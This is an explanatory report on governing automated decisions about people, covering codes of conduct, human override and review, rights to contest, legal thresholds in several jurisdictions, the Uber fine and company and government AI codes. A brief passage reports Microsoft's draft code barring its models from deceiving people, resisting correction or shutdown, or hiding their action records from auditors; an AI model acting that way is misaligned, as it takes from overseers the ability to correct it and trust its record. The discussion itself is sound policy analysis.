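# Codes of conduct, human override and redress as tools for governing automated decisions

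## Automated decisions about people and three ways to govern them

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a person to make a decision about them, or to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that informs the decision. Employers use these systems to sift job applications, lenders to decide who gets credit, and public agencies to check benefit claims and flag suspected fraud. There are three main ways to govern such decisions. Codes of conduct set out good practice for the organisations that build or use the software. Human override and review let a person change the software's output. Rights to contest let the person affected challenge the result.

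A single job application is enough to show where each of them comes in.

### One rejection, step by step

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical case in *Key findings*, part of its 2026 report on automated hiring. A company recruits apprentices and graduates once a year and gets about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment meant to measure personality traits the company wants. The next steps vary by employer, but the ICO's guide for applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), gives their usual order. The numbers below are invented.

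1. Data goes in. The applicant submits a CV or answers questions, sometimes from a chatbot.
2. A score comes out. The software rates the answers on traits such as adaptability and resourcefulness, and combines the ratings using weights that the recruiter has set. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, an applicant rated 50 for adaptability and 70 for resourcefulness scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58.
3. The system applies a threshold. This employer has set it at 60.
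4. The applicant gets a rejection, possibly before any recruiter has read the application. Those with high scores may go on to an interview.

Three parties contributed to that score of 58. The developer, which built and sold the tool, decided how to turn a written answer into a rating for adaptability. The deployer, here the employer, chose the weights and the threshold. The affected person supplied the answers and probably knows little about the rest. Most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was too general for candidates to learn how employers were processing their data. If the score is wrong, the fault may lie with the developer's model or the deployer's settings, and the applicant has no way to tell which.

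The system can go wrong in two directions. It can refuse someone it should have accepted, or accept someone it should have refused. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants would do the job well, and that a threshold of 60 lets 500 people through, of whom 300 are suitable. The employer has then wrongly accepted 200 people and wrongly refused 700. Lower the threshold until 900 get through, 450 of them suitable, and the wrong refusals fall to 550 while the wrong acceptances rise to 450. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Only a better score reduces both. (With 100 jobs on offer most suitable people will lose out at some point anyway. The error is to turn them away here while less suitable people go through.)

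The employer can detect wrongful acceptances more easily than wrongful refusals. It meets wrongly accepted applicants at interview and can still turn them down, but it learns about wrongly refused applicants only if they complain. Complaints concern only refusals, since applicants have no reason to challenge an invitation to interview.

Benefit fraud detection systems wrongly refuse honest claimants when they flag them as suspect. These claimants can face long reviews and lose income while they wait, as the ICO notes in its draft impact assessment for new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO adds that the harm from such errors often falls on the individual rather than the organisation running the system. Without outside governance, the organisation therefore has little incentive to look for wrong refusals, which is a large part of the case for such governance.

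### Before, during and after the decision

A code of conduct is a written set of practices for developers or deployers. Its legal force ranges from none to considerable. It takes effect before the tool scores anyone. For example, it might require the employer to test the scores for bias, tell applicants about the scoring, or keep records that an auditor can check. A good code improves all 10,000 decisions, but it doesn't help the applicant with 58 points if the tool still misjudges them.

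Human override is a person's power to replace or stop the system's output, in this case after it scores an applicant and before the employer rejects them. For example, a recruiter reads the application that scored 58, disagrees with the score and sends the applicant to interview. This can catch an individual mistake before it hurts anyone, but spending three minutes on each of 10,000 applications takes 500 hours, and the employer bought the tool to save that time. The ICO saw this tension in the firms it spoke to, especially when they were rejecting people.

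In human review, a person reconsiders a decision after the system or the employer has made it, usually because the affected person asked. Review is one route to redress, which means correcting or compensating for a wrong decision. A right to contest obliges the deployer to consider the challenge. In the UK, an applicant rejected without a person's involvement can ask how the employer reached the decision, give their own side and have a person reconsider it. Reviewing only disputed decisions takes far less work than checking every application. But applicants have to know that software made the decision and then object to it, and the jobs may be filled by the time anyone looks again.

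In *The ADM moment* (2026), privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min distinguishes two reasons for involving a person in automated decisions. The first is accuracy, because people catch the software's mistakes. The second is self-determination, roughly the idea that a machine alone should not settle anyone's prospects, however good the machine is. Min argues that the first reason weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people, while the second does not, and that privacy law rests on the second. The early history of these laws only partly supports Min's argument.

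### Where the tools came from

The American laws came first, and they dealt with accuracy and discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let consumers find out what a credit bureau held on them and dispute errors. It also required lenders that refused someone because of a credit report to tell them so. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status in lending. Amendments in 1976 added race, age and other grounds, and gave applicants the right to know the reasons for a refusal.

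An applicant could get a false record of a missed payment corrected, but American credit law did not cover how scorers turned a credit history into a number, as Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale pointed out in *The Scored Society* (2014). They wanted private scoring to have basic safeguards too, drawn from the American tradition of due process, which means fair procedure before an authority acts against someone.

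The final text of France's data law, which the Senate adopted in December 1977 and which became law in January 1978, opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 2 distinguished between courts and other decision-makers, a distinction that later laws mostly dropped. If a decision involved judging someone's behaviour, a court could not base it on an automated profile of the person at all, while a public body or a company could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis. Neither rule depended on whether the profile was accurate, which fits Min's reading well. Article 3 fits it less well. It gave everyone the right to know and to contest both the information and the reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them, and a right to contest reasoning is at least partly a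 way to find mistakes.

The same law contained something close to a code of conduct. Under Article 17, the new data protection commission published simplified standards for the most common kinds of processing. An organisation that met one of these standards only had to file a short declaration, and could start processing once it had a receipt. The receipt did not relieve the organisation of any of its responsibilities, so the arrangement was not what would now be called a safe harbour, a rule that protects an organisation from some or all liability if it follows a stated practice.

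Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the French idea to the rest of the EU. It required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their performance at work or their creditworthiness. There were exceptions, including one for contracts. The French government later wrote, in the preamble to a bill published by the Assemblée nationale, that France had done much to inspire the directive. The government had an interest in saying so, but the word "solely" and the focus on profiles do resemble Article 2 of the French law. The rule later became Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Britain kept that article after leaving the EU, then replaced it from February 2026 with a version that permits most such decisions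 as long as safeguards are in place.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) raises a different concern, about automated decisions by government. American administrative law has one procedure for deciding a person's case, with notice and a hearing, and another for making general rules, with public participation. Citron argued that automated systems combine the two. Programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, and the altered rule then decides everyone's case without the public, elected officials or the courts being able to examine it first. A hearing can correct one person's case but leave the faulty code running for everyone else, so Citron proposed quality control of the system itself to replace part of what hearings used to do. This argument for acting before the decision as well as after it applies just as well to an employer's screening tool.

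From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement work in 2027.

### How common automated decisions are

According to the ICO, only 1% of UK businesses used automated decision-making in 2024. The share was 10% among large firms (250 or more staff). The figures come from the government's *UK Business Data Survey 2024*, for which Ipsos interviewed 3,911 businesses. Ipsos put the question only to firms that handle digitised data, about 77% of the total, so the percentages don't cover all UK businesses.

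It is hard to tell whether use has grown since. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 5% of businesses that use AI said they also use automated decision-making, as did 8% of the large ones. Since 41% of businesses with digitised data use AI, and 82% of the large ones, this works out at roughly 2% of all businesses with digitised data and 7% of large ones. That would be a rise overall and a fall among large firms. The two surveys are not really comparable, though, because this time Ipsos asked only AI users, which leaves out any firm with a rule-based scoring system that it does not think of as AI.

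A count of firms is also a poor guide to how many people are affected, because an employer with 10,000 applicants counts the same as a sole trader. A survey of businesses also leaves out government. By November 2025, the UK government's public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems, not all of which make decisions on their own. They include tools for scoring the risk of fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and for choosing whom to investigate over tax.

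The biggest problem is the wording of the question. Both surveys defined automated decision-making as happening without human involvement, so a firm where a manager clicks "reject" on the low scorers can honestly answer no. The ICO acknowledges that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It infers that solely automated decisions, those with no meaningful human involvement, really are uncommon, because people remain involved in so many systems.

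The ICO's work on hiring gives good reason to doubt that. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought the rules on automated decisions probably did not apply to them, but after looking at how they worked, the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates. This was usually because managers were supposed to go through a dashboard of everyone's scores, but the ICO often found evidence that they were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates, who were therefore probably rejected on their scores alone.

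The ICO sought out employers that used these tools, so 16 out of 37 is not a rate for the whole economy, but it does suggest that the official count is too low. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A vendor's poll deserves some caution, but 37% is far above 1% or even 10%. The figures also depend heavily on how automated decision-making is defined. In 2024, financial firms told the Bank of England that 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous.

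Some lawmakers no longer rely on the label. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose how they use computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, significant decisions about people. An Australian employer with a red, amber and green dashboard would find it hard to argue that this requirement doesn't apply.

### Certainty and room for innovation

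The first test of a tool is whether it corrects wrong decisions. It also matters to the organisations subject to it whether the tool clarifies what the law allows and reduces friction. The ICO includes versions of both goals among its own aims.

Regulatory certainty is how well an organisation can predict whether a rule applies to it, what the rule requires and what follows from compliance. The 16 employers may well have misjudged whether the rules applied to them. Many had ordinary procedures for complaints about hiring, but they did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not put the required safeguards in place.

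Room for innovation is the freedom to build, buy and change systems without cost or delay disproportionate to the harm avoided. Certainty and room for innovation need not rise and fall together, although people often talk as if they do. France's 1978 rule for courts was about as certain as a rule can be, but it left no room for decisions based on automated profiles. A duty to keep a person "meaningfully" involved lets an employer use almost any screening tool, but the employer may be unsure whether three minutes of review per application is enough.

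## When a decision counts as automated

Most of the duties on deployers apply only if software played a large enough part in the decision. If a recruiter misjudges an application without using any software, none of the laws compared here entitles the applicant to a review. Lawmakers have set the threshold at very different levels, so the same rejection can count as automated in Colorado and fall outside the rules in California.

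### Five thresholds

The EU has the oldest of the five tests and, as worded, the narrowest. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice reads this right as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it.

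The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

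Britain's replacement, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, has applied since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The law doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO notes that the old ban still applies only to decisions based partly or entirely on sensitive data.

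California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover software that substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that software does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means, weighs it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated, which in practice puts California close to the British test. The rules exempt businesses that meet none of the state's three thresholds, which are revenue of about $28 million, data on 100,000 consumers or households, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data.

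The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on the same day, goes much further. It covers any software whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, nor do tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. That last exclusion may be a large one. If a language model summarises a CV and leaves out the most relevant job, the applicant can be rejected just as they can for a low score, but the tool would probably fall outside the Act.

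Australia's rule starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation must then describe these decisions in its privacy policy, listing separately the kinds the program makes alone and the kinds it contributes to. The rule requires only this disclosure and gives the affected person no means of contesting a decision.

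Laws that count more decisions as automated generally impose lighter duties. The EU prohibits decisions that meet its narrow test unless an exception applies, while Australia covers far more decisions and requires only disclosure. Colorado is in between, and its deployers must give people a notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, a way to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", a human review.

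### Three hard cases

It is not always clear whether a decision counts as automated when a recruiter sees only the top 200 of 10,000 ranked applicants, a bank relies on another firm's credit score, or a benefits official nearly always agrees with the system's recommendation. Courts have ruled on very little of this, so most of the answers below are interpretations of the legal texts.

| Law | Applicants below the top 200 | Bank using another firm's score | Official who nearly always agrees |
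|---|---|---|---|
| EU: "based solely" | Covered | Covered if the bank draws strongly on the score | Covered if the official's part is a formality |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Depends on what the bank's staff do with the score | Covered if the official's part is a formality |
| California: "substantially replace" | Covered, if the business is large enough | Covered only if nobody properly analyses the score and other information | Not covered, because the rules apply to businesses |
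| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Covered, unless other information mattered much more | Probably covered, if the Act applies to the agency |
| Australia: "substantially and directly related" | Covered (disclosure only) | Probably covered (disclosure only) | Covered (disclosure only) |

In the recruiter example, every test covers the 9,800 people below the line because nobody looked at them. If the recruiter gave the other 200 proper consideration, their rejections are not automated in the EU, the UK or California, but they may well be in Colorado. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that the state's draft rules would presume influence whenever a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

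An employer therefore can't use the 200 careful reviews to defend the 9,800 missing ones. The ICO looks for meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate at each stage of hiring, and expects that involvement to be consistent for all candidates within a stage.

The ICO does not count one kind of automatic rejection as a decision. Many employers begin with what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, and automatically reject anyone who answers no. In the ICO's view, the software is enforcing a fixed rule without evaluating anything about the person. A pass mark of 60 in a personality assessment is also a fixed rule, but it applies to a score that the software produced by evaluating the applicant's answers, so the exemption shouldn't cover it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated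 Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for a wider exemption, covering every tool that applies criteria people have set in advance, including eligibility thresholds. The 60-point cut-off, taken on its own, would fit that description.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the bank case in December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the number and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors' weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

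If SCHUFA were right that it had decided nothing, nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The court avoided this result by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low.

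The ruling leaves open how heavily a decision must rely on a score before the scoring itself counts as the decision. Its reasoning also extends well beyond credit. A testing company that scores job applicants for an employer could count as making the hiring decision, even though it never meets the applicants and isn't the one hiring. British courts can take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

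The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) says that Colorado's Act doesn't explicitly address deployers who rely on a tool that a vendor runs for them. The department asked the public who should carry the duties when a staffing agency runs the software and deals with the applicants, but an employer relies on the output. Lenders don't have to send a separate refusal notice under the Act if the one they send under federal credit law also contains what Colorado requires.

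The official is the hardest of the three because a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Suppose the system recommends stopping 1,000 people's benefits and is wrong about 20 of them. A perfect official would agree 980 times, and one who never opened a file would agree 1,000 times. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to know what happened in the 20 cases, or at least how long the official spent on each file and what was in it. 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities says that oversight has to be more than a token gesture, but an outsider who knows only the agreement rate can't apply that standard.

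The table's answer for this official in Colorado is tentative for a different reason. The Act lists essential government services and public benefits among the areas it covers, but it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor processing claims better than a state department.

### The token human

A test that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means gives deployers a reason to add a person to the process, and if regulators take the word literally, it hardly matters what that person does. Someone who clicks "reject" on 10,000 applications after five seconds each finishes in about 14 hours, while reading them would take 500. The clicking does nothing for the applicants, but under a literal test it would remove their rights to an explanation, to a human's intervention and to contest the result, leaving them worse off than if no human had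 been involved.

The "no meaningful human involvement" test is meant to prevent this, and as written it does, but the deployer makes the first, and usually the only, assessment of its own process. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's 2026 report on automated hiring, illustrates the problem. More than 30 employers spoke voluntarily to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. They used software to score CVs and written answers, assess behaviour in games, and predict personality from the language and tone of video interviews. The ICO concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

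Most of this looks like honest misjudgement, but the ICO also describes organisations that intended to take their processing outside the rules on automated decisions. So the incentive influences some employers, though the report does not give their number.

The ICO's evidence is limited because it comes from conversations and documents, not an audit or investigation, and the ICO did not look at whether anyone had suffered harm. Employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably more careful than average, which suggests that practice elsewhere is worse. Even so, some of these volunteers had not completed the risk assessment that data protection law requires before this kind of processing, and only a few regularly reviewed their results for bias.

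New York City's own threshold has had discouraging results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules narrowed this further by requiring that the tool's output be the only factor, outweigh any other single factor, or be used to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

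*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the 95% without an audit report surely used no such tool, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs fell below the threshold, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers argue that nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies, because an employer that decides it is out of scope doesn't have to publish anything or disclose that decision.

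The wording is only part of the explanation, though. The city also checked for violations so lightly that a better definition would have done little for applicants. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the city's enforcement of the law. The city department responsible had received two complaints. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

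### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has tried to prevent the use of a token human reviewer to avoid its law. The Act allows the Attorney General to write presumptions about material influence, which change who has to prove what. Industry wanted such rules to narrow the law. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that a "non-de minimis factor" set a significantly lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace", and that the rules should raise it.

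In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two definitions of a factor too small to count. Under Standard 1 the output's effect had to be "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it was not enough for the employer to show that other things mattered more. Under Standard 2 an output could be too small to count if other, independent information played a "significantly larger role". Neither standard uses percentages, but suppose a software score counts for a fifth of a hiring decision and an interview for the rest. Standard 1 would cover the decision, while Standard 2 would give the employer a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) also judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for deployers to place a tool outside the Act. Crenshaw reports, with approval, that the department had chosen Standard 2 by October.

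Both versions came with the same presumption. The draft presumed that a score, rank or recommendation had materially influenced a decision if three things were true:

1. It was about the person concerned.
2. The decision-maker looked at it, or it determined which information the decision-maker saw.
3. The outcome was consistent with it.

The Attorney General adopted the final version on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the new Rule 6.2, which presumes that an output of this kind influenced the decision if it is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The trigger no longer seems to include the third condition. Instead, a decision that went against the software's output now counts as evidence in the deployer's favour.

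In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The manager can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence. To rebut the presumption, the deployer must show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In the 14-hour exercise, the five seconds per applicant would be evidence against the employer.

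The Chamber of Commerce objected to the October draft, which still had the third condition. Crenshaw argued that the condition confused correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same answer as an accurate tool without being influenced by it. In this view, the presumption would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have people review decisions.

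The first half of this is fair, since a reviewer's agreement with the software doesn't prove that the software influenced the reviewer, just as it didn't for the benefits official. But removing the condition hardly helps business, because the presumption now seems to cover reviewers who disagreed with the software as well as those who agreed.

The point about incentives is weaker. An employer can still get outside the Act by having people review applications properly, and it now has a reason to keep records of their work. Only the employer could produce such evidence, because a rejected applicant cannot know whether the recruiter spent five seconds or twenty minutes. If the state wrongly presumes influence, the employer has some extra notices and reviews to deal with. That is a smaller mistake than an employer wrongly deciding that a tool had no influence, which leaves the applicant unaware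 that there was anything to challenge. It therefore seems right to put the burden of proof on the employer.

A bigger worry is that recording a review could itself become a formality. Software can easily prompt a recruiter to tick "I have independently reviewed this application" before the reject button becomes active. In Standard 1, the Colorado Department of Law listed a better form of possible evidence, a judgement the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. Such a record is hard to fake afterwards, and making it also guards against the reviewer being swayed by the score without noticing. The first draft of Standard 2 did not list it.

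Nobody knows yet how much evidence will be enough. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and in most cases must first give the deployer 60 days to fix the problem. According to Staney, a court order in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for shutting drivers out of their accounts through solely automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when the driver's customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers lost all income from Uber while their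 accounts were closed.

The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

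Uber had already defended itself against this kind of charge in Amsterdam, where drivers from Britain and Portugal sued over deactivations for alleged fraud. It argued that the software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialist team of employees investigated before the company permanently closed an account. The district court accepted this defence in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part in most of the decisions was much more than symbolic. The disagreement suggests that the result of a "solely" test is hard to predict even when the facts are in front of a judge.

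The fine enforces a threshold but does not give drivers redress. The money goes to the Dutch state, and drivers who lost income, some of them eight years before the decision, have to claim it separately.

A lower threshold would not necessarily have helped the drivers. Colorado's test would easily cover software that closes accounts by itself, but the Act has other limits. It covers work only where there is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, and Uber has long maintained that its drivers are independent contractors. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, though it is unclear whether that means all such technology or only controls that other laws require. A driver in Denver whom the software locked out on suspicion of fraud might therefore have no claim under the Act, even though its threshold is much lower than the GDPR's.

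Job applicants in the EU don't face that obstacle, because Article 22 applies regardless of employment status. Regulators are also due to focus on recruitment next, through joint European enforcement work in 2027.

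## Kinds of code of conduct and their legal force

A code of conduct can cover decisions that fall below every legal threshold, because whoever writes it chooses its scope. An employer in Colorado could promise a human review to every rejected applicant, including those whose CVs the software had only summarised. Whether an applicant could hold the employer to that promise depends on the kind of code. Some codes are statements of intent that a company can drop at any time, but judges have to take others into account.

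| Kind of code | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's rules for its own AI models | The developer | Nobody outside the company | The developer, though outsiders can test the models | Usually nothing, unless the code was a public promise |
| Company's rules for its customers | The developer | Customers, through their contracts | The developer | The customer can lose the service |
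| Professional code | A professional society | Individual professionals | The society | At most, discipline by the society |
| Voluntary code from governments | Governments | Nobody legally; organisations choose to follow it | Usually nobody independent | No legal penalty |
| Sector code under the GDPR | An industry association, with a regulator's approval | Organisations that join | An independent monitoring body | Suspension or exclusion from the code |
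| Voluntary code under Article 95 of the EU's AI Act | Developers, deployers or their associations | Organisations that join | Whoever the code names | Whatever the code provides |
| Code of practice under Article 56 of the AI Act | Independent experts | Developers that sign | The European Commission | Loss of the advantages of signing |
| Statutory code | A regulator, because a law requires it | Everyone the underlying law covers | The regulator and the courts | The breach can count against the organisation in court |

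In most rows, an organisation that breaks the code may also have broken a law, and the ordinary penalties for that still apply.

### Rules that companies write

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and gave the public six weeks to comment. The code governs how the software itself behaves. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the company's models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Neither the businesses that use the models nor their users can switch these rules off.

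Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, looks at the draft from the position of an organisation that buys such a model. The code ranks first, the buyer's policies second and the user's preferences third. If an employer built its screening tool on one of these models, the employer would be the buyer and the recruiter would be the user. The applicant would have no place in the ranking, except perhaps as the user of a chatbot that asks the interview questions.

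Two of the draft's rules could still help an applicant. A model must accept a human override, and it must not hide the record of its actions from auditors. A recruiter could overrule the score of 58, and an auditor could investigate it, but neither rule requires the employer to appoint anyone to do so.

The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not others that the company uses or hosts, so an employer would have to find out which model runs its tool. Microsoft isn't using the code in training yet, but plans to revise it around the end of 2026 and use the new version to guide development from 2027. The company describes the code as a "north star", not a guarantee of present performance, and the code doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties. Hennis advises buyers to treat it as evidence of the vendor's position, not as a safeguard.

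Microsoft checks its own models, but outsiders can also test whether models follow published rules of this kind. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against three developers' specifications for model behavior. A judge model graded each response against a statement from the specification. In the main analysis, the same model wrote and graded the responses, using its own developer's rules. If a model fails its own grading, the developer can hardly blame an outsider for misreading the rules. However, a model may miss the same problem both when it answers and when it grades.

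Microsoft also has a code for its business customers, the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which has legal force because it is part of their contracts. The April 2025 version bans customers from using the services to make decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if the application may have a consequential impact on matters such as someone's finances, job opportunities or legal position. The ban would cover the employer with 10,000 applicants, and it applies whether or not the decision is solely automated. Microsoft can, at its sole discretion, cut off a customer that breaks the code.

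Losing access could be a severe penalty for a company whose product runs on the service. But the rejected applicant isn't a party to the contract and normally can't enforce it. For the penalty to apply, Microsoft would have to learn of the breach, decide that the oversight was not "appropriate", and turn away a paying customer for the sake of someone it has never dealt with.

Professional societies write codes for individuals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) expects AI professionals to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, and accepts that they may sometimes need to blow the whistle. An engineer who discovers that a personality score predicts nothing therefore has a clear reason to speak up. But nobody needs a licence to build hiring software, so a society can't stop an expelled member from building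 it.

### Voluntary codes from governments

In September 2023, Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Companies that sign it commit to measures under six principles, including safety, fairness, and human oversight and monitoring. The oversight measures concern the system as a whole. A company should watch for harmful effects after release and act on them, but the code doesn't require a person to reconsider an individual's rejected application. The government intended the code to fill the gap until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. The code itself contains no penalties and sets up no independent body to check the signatories.

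The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, followed in October 2023 with a code for organisations developing advanced AI systems, drawn up through what they called the Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks before release and reporting publicly on what a system can and can't do. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, added a reporting framework. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. This lets anyone compare two developers on the same point, which separate company statements don't allow. Companies still choose whether to report, and those that do supply the evidence about themselves.

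Both codes concern the newest kinds of AI, so neither is aimed at a bank that scores borrowers with a conventional statistical model.

### Codes under EU law

Article 40 of the GDPR provides for a stricter kind of code. A trade association, such as one for recruitment agencies, can write a code on how its members should handle personal data and submit it to the data protection regulator, which approves it only if the safeguards are sufficient. Under Article 41, a monitoring body then checks the private companies that join. The regulator must accredit this body, which has to be independent, have a complaints procedure, and suspend or exclude members that break the code. The regulator can fine the monitoring body if it fails to act. Public authorities don't need such a monitor, so a benefits agency could follow a code with less supervision than a recruiter.

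A member can use the code to help show that it complies with the GDPR, and a regulator setting a fine must take membership into account. The code is also more useful to a rejected applicant than a company's principles, because the applicant can complain to an independent body and use the code's out-of-court dispute procedure, if the code provides one.

A regulator's approval doesn't make the contents of a code lawful, however. The German credit bureau SCHUFA followed a code that its association had drawn up and a regulator had approved. The code let bureaus keep records for three years of people's discharge from their debts after insolvency, while the public insolvency register deleted the same information after six months. In December 2023, on the day it ruled on SCHUFA's scoring, the EU's Court of Justice also held that credit bureaus could not keep such records for longer than the public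 register did, and that a code could not count in their favour if it led to a different result from the GDPR's own test.

The EU's AI Act uses codes in two different ways. The first, under Article 95, is to encourage organisations to apply some or all of the Act's high-risk requirements to systems outside the high-risk class. Those requirements are already compulsory for most AI used in hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits, so an Article 95 code adds little for these tools. It could matter for a tool that falls just outside the class, such as one that only does a narrow preparatory task and doesn't profile anyone. Developers, deployers and their associations can write these codes, which can also cover wider matters such as energy use or staff training.

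Article 56 concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as a base for other companies' products. The Act places compulsory duties on developers of these models, and the code of practice sets out ways to meet them. Independent experts prepared the code in a process involving many interested parties, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up to Code* by Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC, 2025). The final text, from July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and the third only to developers of the most advanced ones.

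A company that signs the code of practice gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission states that developers can rely on the safety chapter to meet the Act's obligations on systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing doesn't exempt a company from the Act (Kroet, 2025). A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same obligations.

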